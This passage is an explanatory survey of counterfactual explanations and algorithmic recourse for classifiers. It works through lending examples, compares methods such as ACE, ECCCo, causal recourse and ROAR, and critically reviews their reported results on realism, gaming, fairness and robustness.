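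Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE with DiME, their earlier diffusion method, on photographs of celebrities. These are the results for switching a classifier's output on whether a person is smiling, using Manhattan distance for ACE:

| Measure | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real images (lower is better) | 3.17 | 1.27 |
| The same, measured against other photographs | 4.89 | 3.97 |
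| Similarity to the original face (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Facial attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.94 |

The first row overstates ACE's advantage because it compares the counterfactuals, which keep most of their originals' pixels, with a set that includes those originals. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this and added the second measure, which reduces the advantage from 60% to 19%. They also write that ACE beats DiME on every measure for these photographs, but when the task was to change apparent age, the Manhattan version altered slightly more attributes than DiME (3.20 against 3.13). ACE's counterfactuals were also less varied.

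ACE switched the smile classifier's output for 99.9% of images. It was less successful on the more complex pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, where it switched the label between zebra and sorrel horse in 47% of cases with Manhattan distance and 81% with Euclidean distance. Newer methods, such as the latent-space attacks mentioned in the previous section, search only images that a generator can produce.

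ACE's images also suggested faults in the classifier that Jeanneret and colleagues could test by taking photographs. Many counterfactuals for "old" showed a frown, and when one person frowned for a photograph, the classifier's output changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier mislabelled high cheekbones as a smile. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These tests used individual photographs, so they show that the errors can happen but not how often.

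### Why attacks on some classifiers are recognisable

No filter is necessary if the classifier has had adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model with altered images as it learns and train it to give those images their original labels. Jeanneret and colleagues cite many papers in which attacks on such classifiers changed the images in meaningful ways.

A simplified linear classifier that distinguishes two digits shows why. Suppose one pixel, part of a pen stroke, has an average brightness of 0.8 for the first digit and 0.2 for the second. A thousand background pixels each average 0.51 for the first digit and 0.49 for the second. If every pixel has a weight of 1, the stroke pixel puts an average image 0.3 points on the correct side of the boundary, and the background adds 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points. The classifier therefore relies mostly on the background.

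If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the stroke's contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but the background's falls from 10 to −90. Training against such attacks pushes the background weights towards zero, because a pixel is useful only if the digits differ there by more than the attacker can change it. Changing the label then requires a visible change to the stroke.

The background pixels in this example are real clues, like the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. After adversarial training, the classifier depends more on features that people also use, but it tends to be less accurate on unaltered images because it no longer uses some useful clues. A hospital that retrained its classifier this way would get clearer explanations, but they would describe the retrained model, not the original. A recognisable change also doesn't prove that the model uses the right features,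 because a classifier could resist faint noise and still rely on a watermark.

### Does the realism come from the model or the generator?

Prototypes, density estimates and generators all define a realistic case using something other than the model's decision boundary. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues argue that the resulting explanations can hide what the model has learned. They trained a simple digit classifier and used three search methods to change an image of a 9 so that it would be classified as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost identical to the original. A search designed to increase the classifier's certainty produced an image resembling an adversarial example. REVISE produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability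 of being a 7.

The two images other than the REVISE one show that the classifier also labels as 7 images that people would never call a 7. Anyone who saw only the REVISE image might miss this and conclude that the classifier recognises 7s as people do. Similarly, Van Looveren and Klaise got their most realistic digits when they dropped the label term, so that the model labelled the sample and checked the results but no longer guided the search. ACE could also make a classifier look more reliable than it is, because its filter removes the kind of noise that would reveal how fragile an undefended classifier is.

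Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real cases with the wanted label, and faithful if it could have come from what the model has learned about that label. To estimate what the model has learned, they treat inputs with a high score for the label as likely and draw samples by moving random inputs towards higher scores, with some noise at each step. Their search method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual sum, one for inputs with a low score for the wanted label and one for inputs where the model cannot rule out other labels.

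They compared the searches on California housing data, using ordinary neural networks and joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower numbers are better:

| Model | Search | Distance from the model's samples | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
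| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The most faithful counterfactuals were the least realistic for the ordinary networks, but faithfulness and realism largely coincided for the joint energy models, where REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. This supports the view that the conflict between faithfulness and realism comes from what a model has learned.

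The measure of faithfulness has weaknesses, however. It favours ECCCo because ECCCo optimises for the same high scores that define the samples. On digits, the simple classifier's results ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248. A high score is also a doubtful sign that an input is typical under the model. Our linear house model predicts higher values for larger houses without limit, so its most "typical" expensive house would be infinitely large unless someone capped the floor area. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

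A good reply to the objection is that a valid counterfactual is true of the model, whichever generator produced it. The generator only selects which of many true statements to present, and a homeowner needs one about houses that exist. But a realistic counterfactual is not evidence that the model is sound. The main worry in the dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) is that a narrow focus on plausibility "can mislead us into trusting fundamentally untrustworthy systems".

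### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

If a model's faithful counterfactuals are unrealistic, developers can also change the model. *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and three colleagues, generates counterfactuals while the model is still learning and uses them to correct it. Write s for the model's score for the wanted label, x′ for a counterfactual and x⁺ for a random real case with that label. Training minimises

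classification loss + λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ (loss on small changes) + λ₃ [s(x′)² + s(x⁺)²]

The λ₁ term lowers the score of the counterfactual and raises that of the real case. Suppose a linear classifier predicts whether a house is priced above or below £500,000. The counterfactual has 75 square metres and five bedrooms, and the real case has 125 square metres and four bedrooms. The term increases the weight on floor area and reduces the weight on bedrooms, so later counterfactuals will add more floor area. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two scores converge.

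The λ₂ term is a form of adversarial training. The search for a counterfactual changes the input step by step, and the model learns to give the original label to the last input in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The λ₃ term keeps the scores from growing too large.

To protect a feature that people cannot change, such as age, the program gives x⁺ the same age as x′. Because the two do not differ in age, the λ₁ term strengthens only the other features, which makes the model relatively less sensitive to age. The paper proves this for linear classifiers under restrictive assumptions, including that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class.

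The experiments used four artificial datasets and five real ones, and compared small neural networks with conventionally trained versions of the same networks. The protected feature was age in the four real tables and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digit images. The cost is the Manhattan distance from the original input. These are the results on the real datasets:

| Dataset | Reduction in distance from real cases | Change in cost with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, new and conventional training |
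|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | no clear change | 68%, 99% |
| California Housing | 11% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | +18% | 72%, 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | −66% | 94%, 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | +35% | 100%, 100% |

The last column is for searches that could change any feature. The other columns average only over valid counterfactuals, so they leave out the 28% of searches that failed on the credit card data. A longer search might have succeeded in some of those cases.

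The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles and uses a second measure, which compares whole sets of counterfactuals with real cases. By that measure, implausibility fell by between 25% and 63% on the four real tabular datasets, while the result for digits was too uncertain to interpret. According to the appendix, costs fell for most datasets when the search could change any feature, but its table shows a fall in only four of nine.

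Robustness improved more consistently. Under strong attacks, the accuracy of some conventional models dropped almost to zero, while the new models held up well. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The paper suggests that the conventional model was more accurate there because it relied on meaningless associations. But those associations helped it predict cases it had not seen in training, so they would be useful to a lender. On the same dataset, the new model was also more sensitive to age than the conventional one, even though age was the feature that training was supposed to protect. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell to zero.

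Training also takes longer. One image classifier took 30 to 45 minutes to train instead of 15, though using the method only in the second half of training also brought improvements.

The results depended on which search was used during training, which is relevant to the dispute about generators. ECCCo generally gave the best results, while REVISE often gave smaller gains and sometimes made counterfactuals less realistic. This would make sense if REVISE's realism comes from its generator, because a counterfactual that already looks realistic leaves little for training to correct. However, the main tests also used ECCCo to measure the results, so they are weaker evidence of how the trained models would perform with other searches.

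### When to prefer the unrealistic counterfactual

A developer testing a model for faults should start with a search that has no realism penalty. Real inputs do not always resemble the training data. Attackers alter them, people make typing errors, and a company may start using its model in a new country. The counterfactual with five bedrooms in 75 square metres shows that the model adds £70,000 for each bedroom regardless of the space available. A seller could exploit this by putting up partition walls. A search that relied on a good generator would never produce such a house, so the developer would miss the problem.

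Running a realistic search as well lets the developer compare the two distances. If faint noise changes a digit's label but a realistic change requires a whole new stroke, the model is accepting images that it should reject, and the developer may want to retrain it. If the distances are similar, the model has no obvious shortcut near that input, though it may have one elsewhere.

Realistic counterfactuals are better than noise for finding mistakes that happen in ordinary use. Jeanneret and colleagues would have learned from noise that their classifier was fragile, but it would not have led them to test frowns and cheekbones.

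## From explanation to action: advice on obtaining a better decision

A changed input can be realistic but useless as advice. Many borrowers are 35, for example, but a 50-year-old applicant cannot become 35. Recourse means actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) showed how a lender with a linear model can find such actions and prove that some applicants have none.

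### Which changes count as possible

Their method starts from an action set, which lists the changes open to one person. Age is immutable, so its only permitted change is zero. An applicant can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can close credit cards only in whole numbers. The program then solves this problem:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = y′, with a in A(x)

Here a is a list of changes and A(x) is the action set of a person with file x. Because the model is linear and the changes come from a grid of permitted values, an integer program can search every permitted action. In tests by Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that no permitted action would change the decision.

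The second invented lender computes a score of 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.4 × open loans, with income and savings in thousands of pounds. Our applicant scores 2 but needs 3. Suppose she could earn at most £5,000 more, save at most £3,000 by spending less, and close her loan. Together these changes would add 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.95 points, less than the 1 point she needs, so she has no recourse. Her closest counterfactual is still true of the model, since £20,000 more income would raise her score to 3, but she can't increase her income that much.

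If people could set every feature to any value in its range, everyone would have recourse, unless the model refused everybody. A single fixed feature removes this guarantee. Limits on how far the other features can change also matter, and Ustun and colleagues recommend setting them loosely so that a lender doesn't wrongly tell someone that nothing can be done. A measure of how difficult each change is can then identify demands that are possible in theory but drastic in practice.

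They measure cost in percentiles. For audits, the cost of an action is the largest percentile shift in any one feature, so a raise that takes someone from the 40th to the 65th percentile of income costs 0.25. For advice, they use a cost that is higher for the same shift near the top. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs 0.69, while going from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. (The printed formula has its fraction upside down, which would make both costs negative.) To give the applicant several options, the program forbids each combination of features it has already suggested, much as Russell's method does.

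### Who has no recourse

An audit solves this problem for everyone the model refuses. In their first audit, Ustun and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit card customers and assumed that people could change only their spending, payments and education. They trained nine versions of a model, varying the strength of a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With a weak penalty, everyone had recourse. Stronger penalties had little effect on accuracy, but they removed features that people could change and left some customers with no recourse. The median cost for those who still had recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

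The audit also identified the cause, a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to make that change.

In another audit, Ustun and colleagues tested a model on people unlike those in its training data. They trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same group without the 14,380 who were under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of reversing a denial was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A bank that buys a scoring model built on older customers could unknowingly make denials harder for young applicants to reverse.

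The same audit shows that the advice depends heavily on the choices of whoever writes the action set. Its action set allowed every feature to change except age and number of dependants. The changes suggested to one 28-year-old included having a payment 60 to 89 days late, though the record showed no such payments. The model must have given these late payments a favourable weight, and the action set did not rule out the suggestion.

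Even sensible rules about features may not suit a particular applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore adds constraints for each individual. These can be hard, as for a parent who cannot work evenings, or soft, as for one who would rather not.

### Why a changed feature is not an action

Ustun and colleagues apply each change to the file and leave every other figure the same, but in real life changing one thing often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proved in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, in general, making the changes listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if the changed features affect no others. Otherwise the person must also keep the affected features from changing. Our applicant's closest counterfactual has £20,000 more income and the same savings, so to match it exactly she would have to spend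 everything she would normally have saved from the raise.

They therefore search over actions instead of changed files:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x′(a)) = y′

Here x′(a) is the file that results once the effects of the action have passed through a structural causal model. Suppose that for our lender's applicants, each extra £1,000 of income adds £200 to savings. In thousands of pounds, savings = 0.2 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

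1. Work out u from her file. Someone earning £40,000 would have £8,000 if u were zero. She has £4,000, so her u is −4.
2. Raise her income by r, and keep the savings equation and her u as they are.
3. Compute the rest of the file. Her savings become 0.2 × (40 + r) − 4 = 4 + 0.2r, and her score becomes 2 + 0.05r + 0.10 × 0.2r = 2 + 0.07r.

She reaches 3 when r = 1/0.07 = 14.3, so she needs a raise of £14,300, not £20,000. The raise increases her savings by about £2,900.

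On the scales used earlier, this new file is further from her original one than the closest counterfactual, with a Manhattan distance of 1.52 rather than 1.33. But she only has to bring about the raise, which is a change of 0.95. A program that found the closest file first and then worked out how to reach it would miss this easier route. The earlier proof that she had no recourse also fails under the causal model. A raise of £5,000 would add £1,000 to her savings, so her three permitted actions are together worth 1.05 points, which is enough.

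An action can also fail because of its side effects. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield may not improve. The applicant to the first invented lender had the same problem when a better-paid job reset her years of employment to zero.

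A causal model also separates features that nobody can change from features that change only indirectly. People cannot set their own credit score, but it rises when they pay off debts. An action set should therefore exclude direct changes to the score but allow it to change as a result of other actions.

Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky in the German Credit data. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual advice, whereas the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. However, these differences in effort are calculated inside a causal model that the researchers fitted with linear regression.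 Causal advice can never require more effort under that model, because it is defined as the action that requires the least. The experiment therefore measures how much effort causal advice would save if the causal model were right.

### When the causal model is wrong or unknown

If our applicant saves only £100 of each extra £1,000, a raise of £14,300 brings her score to 2.86 and the lender refuses her again. The advice that ignored savings would still have worked, as it would for anyone whose savings don't fall when their income rises. In this case the causal advice requires a smaller raise because it relies on an effect of income on savings that may not happen.

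More data cannot always settle whether an action will work. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the people who got a raise have large savings, and so do half of those who didn't. The raise may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have turned every spender into a saver and every saver into a spender. Both explanations fit the trial equally well, but for a woman with small savings, the first predicts that a raise would change nothing and the second that it would give her large savings.

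The paper offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. The first averages over many possible equations and requires the expected score to exceed the threshold by some multiple of its standard deviation. If the estimated effect on savings is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a margin of two standard deviations raises the recommended figure from £14,300 to £16,700. The second estimates the average effect among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action does not affect. This requires no assumptions about the form of the equations, but the applicant may not respond as the average person does. Both methods still require someone to know which features affect which.

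Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that when an applicant follows advice and reapplies months later, the lender is making a second decision about the same person, some of whose hidden circumstances may have changed. They develop methods for learning the effects of recourse from records of people before and after they acted. If people's other circumstances stayed much the same, such records could show whether raises turn spenders into savers, which the trial could not. A lender could collect them from customers who reapply, although people whose efforts failed may be less likely to do so.

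### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

The savings equation covers only what the lender records, not whether the applicant will repay. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera mention borrowing from family as a way to increase a bank balance. Our applicant could get her loan by borrowing £10,000 from her sister, but she would then have two debts to repay.

Researchers call an action gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome that the model predicts, and improvement if it changes the outcome itself. If a lender's model uses the number of pets an applicant owns, buying two parrots to get a loan is gaming, even if the applicant reports them honestly, because the parrots don't make the applicant more likely to repay.

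Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, studies how people change their data to get a better decision and how to design models that withstand this. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) points out that this field uses the same loan example as research on recourse. Strategic classification treats an applicant who alters her file to cross the threshold as a risk to the lender, while research on recourse treats her as a customer whom the lender should help. The usual defence is to rely less on features that are easy to manipulate, but this can make the model less accurate because those features can be highly predictive. Defences against gaming can also burden honest applicants.

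König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, leave the features in the model and change the advice. Their method adds the real outcome to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(good outcome after a, given x) ≥ γ

Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. The three kinds of advice differ as follows:

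| Method | What the advice must achieve | Possible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The model accepts the changed file | Have no cough |
| Causal recourse | The model accepts the file that results from the action | Take cough drops |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The visitor is probably not infected | Get vaccinated |

A visitor who gets vaccinated also wants to be let in. König and colleagues show that if the model's average score matches the real chance of a good outcome, γ, the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the probability of acceptance is at least 90%.

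They compared the methods in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In the three settings where gaming was possible and took little effort, almost nobody who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse improved. One of these settings predicted programming skill. Both methods recommended adding activity to a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whereas improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or work experience. In the fourth setting, every feature was a cause of the outcome, and causal recourse led to improvement about half the time because its recommendations were designed only to reach the 50% threshold. Improvement took more effort than gaming. The experiments also assumed correct causal knowledge, which few lenders have.

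König and colleagues defend the more demanding advice by arguing that if a lender promises to accept applicants who game its model, it is promising to make mistakes, and if it makes no such promise, it may be sending people to do useless work. This is convincing for loans, since a borrower who cannot repay is also harmed. It is weaker for a job seeker, who may gain a salary from an employer's mistake. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose, and they recommend showing ordinary counterfactuals to people who want to contest a decision.

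### When many people follow the same advice

Gaming can stop working once it becomes common. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that invites programmers to interview if they have a master's degree or a busy GitHub profile. Free tools can fill a profile with automatic activity. If many rejected applicants are advised to have a busier profile and use these tools, a busy profile will no longer indicate skill, and the next version of the model will give it no weight. Lenders and employers retrain models for other reasons too, but in this case the advice stops working because applicants followed it.

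Their analysis depends on whether a feature is a cause or an effect of the outcome. For example, a degree makes people more skilled, while GitHub activity results from skill. They prove that advice to change effects always alters the relation between the features and the outcome, although the change may be too small to affect decisions. In an experiment with college admissions data, they retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and stayed the same under improvement-focused recourse. They had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the result applies to cases where gaming the model is easier than improving, and doesn't show how common those cases are.

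Advice to change only causes can also fail. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree and a busy profile, and 55% of these are qualified, so the company accepts them all. Among people without a degree, only the qualified have busy profiles, so the company rejects the rest and advises them to get a degree. They do, but they are less able to work independently than most people, and only 18% become qualified. Their applications now look the same as those of the earlier graduates. If they make up 20% of the new training data, only 43% of people with a degree and a busy profile are qualified. The updated model then rejects everyone in that group, including graduates who never needed advice.

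König and colleagues show that this cannot happen under certain conditions, such as when the hidden influences on a person change at random between applications. Without such conditions, the only complete remedy is a model that ignores effects, which may be much less accurate.

A lender can also plan for people's reactions when it builds the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear model, predicts how people will act on its advice and how this will change their features and true outcomes, and retrains the model on the result. This repeats until the model stops changing, which the paper proves will happen if people's reactions are weak enough relative to the effort of acting. On partly simulated and real credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that gave people less reason to game them. The method needs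 the same causal knowledge that is hard to obtain for a single applicant.

Even when the scoring model stays the same, advice can fail because too many people follow it. Suppose a university has 100 places, the last student admitted scored 70, and the university advises 50 rejected applicants on how to reach 70. If they all succeed and next year's other applicants are like this year's, 150 people will have the required score and 50 of them will be rejected. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing who receives advice and what score to tell them to aim for. In experiments, giving each person a separate target made the advice more likely to work but harder to follow. A shared target was generally the better compromise when a low or medium success rate was acceptable.

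### Whether recourse leads to more wrong decisions

The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, which is where a good model is least certain. Fokkema and colleagues show that moving people there increases the number of errors. Imagine 100 refused applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses them all, it is wrong about 10. Now suppose that they follow its advice and just reach a threshold set at a 50% chance of repaying:

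- In what the paper calls the compliant case, their chances really do rise to 50%. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 50.
- In the defiant case, only their files change. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 90.

The paper proves that errors increase in both cases whenever the model was the best possible before anyone received advice. In an example with two equal-sized groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution, the error rate rises from 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant one.

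In the compliant case, it is doubtful that more errors mean more harm. Before the advice, 10 of the 100 applicants would have repaid a loan, but none received one. Afterwards, all 100 receive one, and 50 repay while 50 default. If the lender sets its threshold at the break-even point, lending to applicants who just reach it leaves the lender no worse off on average than refusing them. Whether the applicants are better off depends on how much a default hurts compared with how much a loan helps, and an error count weighs the two equally.

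Advice can also direct people beyond the decision boundary. Improvement-focused recourse with γ = 0.95 would require the 100 applicants to have a 95% chance of repaying, so the lender would be wrong about only 5 of them. Fokkema and colleagues are right that methods that just look for realistic or robust counterfactuals would achieve this only by luck, because these methods don't account for the chance of a good outcome.

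Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On census data, five neural networks had error rates of about 16% without recourse and between 25% and 38% with it. But for one model based on decision trees, the rate fell from 15% to 5% when people followed counterfactuals found with the method of Wachter and colleagues. On one credit dataset the results were too uncertain to interpret, partly because several models were worse than approving everyone. In these tests, a second model supplied the outcomes instead of real people acting on the advice, on the assumption that changing people's features really changed their chances.

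A lender that expects people to follow its advice may raise its threshold. Suppose everyone who can reach our lender's threshold by adding up to one point will do so, and the lender therefore raises it from 3 to 4. Applicants who score between 3 and 4 must now raise their scores to get loans they would have received under the old threshold, while those below 3 still cannot get one. If the effort is only gaming, it benefits no one. If it is real improvement, the same people get loans as before but fewer default. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use because it is not reliably beneficial. Their results support that conclusion for advice that takes people only as far as the decision boundary, but not for advice that makes repayment very likely.

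### Who has to do more

Two people with identical files may need different amounts of effort to get the same decision. Suppose another applicant has the same figures as ours but lives in an expensive city, where people save only £50 of each extra £1,000 they earn. She needs a raise of £18,200, compared with £14,300 for our applicant. The lender's model treats them identically, so someone who checked only its decisions would find nothing wrong.

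Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German Credit data without gender, then compared how difficult recourse was for men and women with the same actual outcomes and similar predicted risks. The difficulty still differed between men and women. Removing a sensitive feature from a model therefore doesn't ensure that recourse is equally easy across groups.

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to build fairness into the advice. Their program produces a menu of up to five changes for everyone, such as "£5,000 more income and 40 more points on your credit score". They define fairness between two groups in several ways:

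- Individual equal effectiveness means that the share of people who can succeed with at least one change on the menu is about the same in both groups.
- Group equal effectiveness means that the share who succeed with the single most effective change is about the same.
- Equal choice means that both groups have the same number of changes that work for most of their members, which the experiments set at 60%.
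- Hybrid fairness combines individual equal effectiveness with equal choice.

These definitions can give different results. Suppose one change works for 70 of 100 refused men and 50 of 100 refused women, and a second change works for everyone else. The menu meets the individual definition because everyone has a change that works. But the best single change works for 70% of the men and 50% of the women, so the men have one change that works for most of them and the women have none.

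The program finds its menus by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it adjusts one feature in one of the changes. It then receives a reward that rises with the share of people who succeed and falls with the gap between the groups and the size of the changes. Ezzeddine and colleagues tested it on Alzheimer's records, the Adult census data and SSL, a set of criminal justice records. The groups were defined by race in Adult and by gender in the others. Each cell gives the percentage of people in each group who succeeded with a single menu for the whole dataset:

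| Definition | Alzheimer's | Adult | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual equal effectiveness | 87, 83 | 100, 100 | 98, 94 |
| Group equal effectiveness | 76, 79 | 100, 100 | 98, 94 |
| Equal choice | 61.6, 61.1 | 97.5, 98.5 | 98, 92 |
| Hybrid | 85, 86 | 99, 100 | 98, 92 |

When the program made separate menus for clusters of similar people, success rates generally rose on the Alzheimer's data. However, one gap between the groups reached 11.1 points, slightly above the study's limit of 10. Both groups always had the same number of widely effective changes.

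Advice can work equally often for two groups but require larger changes from one of them. On the SSL data, the menus for individual equal effectiveness worked for about 92% of both groups in the paper's comparison of quality, but the average change was 0.093 for one group and 0.136 for the other, nearly 50% larger. Hybrid fairness almost closed this gap, with averages of 0.280 and 0.264, but it made the changes about three times as large for one group and twice as large for the other, which seems to benefit neither. DiCE, which gives each person separate answers and has no fairness rule, succeeded for everyone in both groups on the Alzheimer's and Adult data, though its changes were larger. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from making many people share a short menu.

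The paper also treats some features as actionable that few people could usefully change. In the SSL data, they include a person's age at their latest arrest, which can rise only if the police arrest them again. In the Alzheimer's data, they include scores on tests of memory and daily functioning. A patient who practised for the memory test might change the prediction but would still have the disease, so a menu that is equally effective for men and women would only give them an equal chance to game the model.

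## When the advice stops being valid

The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so even a slight shift of the boundary can make it invalid. Our loan applicant earns £40,000 and scores 2, but needs 3. Her closest counterfactual under scaled Manhattan distance has £20,000 more income. Suppose she gets that raise, but the lender has since retrained its model, reducing the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.049. She now scores 2.94, and the lender refuses her again.

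If small changes to a model are as likely to lower the score of an input on the boundary as to raise it, this kind of advice will fail about half the time. Retraining is also only one of the things that can go wrong. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, survey research on four kinds of robustness:

- Robustness to model changes means that the advice still works after the lender retrains its model.
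- Robustness to model multiplicity means that it works for other models that are about as accurate as the lender's.
- Robustness to noisy execution means that it works if the person slightly misses the advised figures.
- Robustness to input changes means that similar people get similar advice.

### How often advice fails

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) measured how often counterfactuals failed after retraining. They computed counterfactuals for one model and tested them on another, which was trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data, on small-business loans from a later period, or on data about students from a different school. With logistic regression, 46% to 71% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed. Rates well above half suggest that the decision boundary had moved systematically further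 from the people who needed to cross it.

Advice can fail even when a model is retrained on the same data. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, retrained small neural networks, changing only the random starting weights. Across four datasets, the new networks disagreed with the originals on fewer than 5% of test cases. Yet on breast cancer data, half of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed on the new networks. Equally good models tend to disagree near the decision boundary, where the search places its counterfactuals.

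When execution is noisy, we can calculate directly how often the advice fails under a linear model. Suppose our applicant's actual raise follows a normal distribution around her target, with a standard deviation of £1,500. She falls short of the required £20,000 half the time if she aims for exactly that amount, and about 5% of the time if she aims for £22,500.

Input changes are different because similar people can get different advice that is valid for each of them. The invented lender with a forest of three trees approves people who earn over £45,000 and have over £5,000 in savings, or who earn over £38,000 and have over £8,000 in savings. For an applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £6,300, the closest counterfactual is to earn £5,000 more. For another applicant with the same income and savings of £6,400, it is to have £1,600 more in savings.

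The two neighbours get different advice, but their distances are almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.32. The distance to the closest counterfactual cannot differ much between similar people who can make the same changes, because either of them could first match the other's figures and then follow the other's advice. If a search finds very different distances for two such people, it has missed a closer counterfactual for at least one of them. According to Jiang and colleagues, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by training neural networks for which gradient searches found easier recourse for one group than for another. One suggested remedy is to start the search from random points.

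### Planning for the worst model

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR, which looks for advice that works even under the least favourable model in a chosen set. If w stands for the model's weights and Δ for the set of changes that the lender might make to them, ROAR solves

minimise over x′ the maximum over δ in Δ of: loss(f(x′) with weights w + δ, y′) + λ d(x′, x)

The search alternates between the two parts of the problem:

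1. Start from the person's own figures.
2. Find the change in Δ that makes the loss largest for the current candidate.
3. Move the candidate a small step to reduce the sum under that changed model.
4. Repeat until the sum stops falling.

Suppose our lender expects no weight to change by more than 10%. The worst model for our applicant then has weights of 0.045 on income, 0.09 on savings and −0.44 on open loans. With a raise of £20,000, she would score only 2.62 under it. To reach 3 she needs a raise of about £28,500, a distance of 1.9 instead of 1.33. Every model in the set would then approve her. But if the weight on income fell by 15%, she would score 2.91 even if the other weights stayed the same.

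These are the results for logistic regression, with the average cost in Manhattan distance followed by the share of counterfactuals that were still valid on the second model:

| Change in the data | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 1.02, 54% | 0.85, 53% | 3.13, 94% |
| Later business loans | 3.57, 31% | 1.50, 16% | 3.14, 98% |
| Different school | 8.37, 29% | 5.29, 43% | 10.88, 67% |

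ROAR's advice required between two and nearly four times as much estimated effort as that of Ustun and colleagues, although Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR does not substantially increase it. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the extra effort but does not guarantee that the advice will work, since the loss is only a penalty and the search can stop too early. For neural networks, ROAR works on a linear approximation of the model near the person's input. On the original credit data, 22% of its counterfactuals for these networks were invalid before anything had changed.

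*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) tested whether ROAR's advice still works when people follow it imprecisely. With linear models it nearly always did, but it could require changes up to 30 times as large as those the paper's own method recommended. Changes that large would withstand almost any disturbance, but few people could make them.

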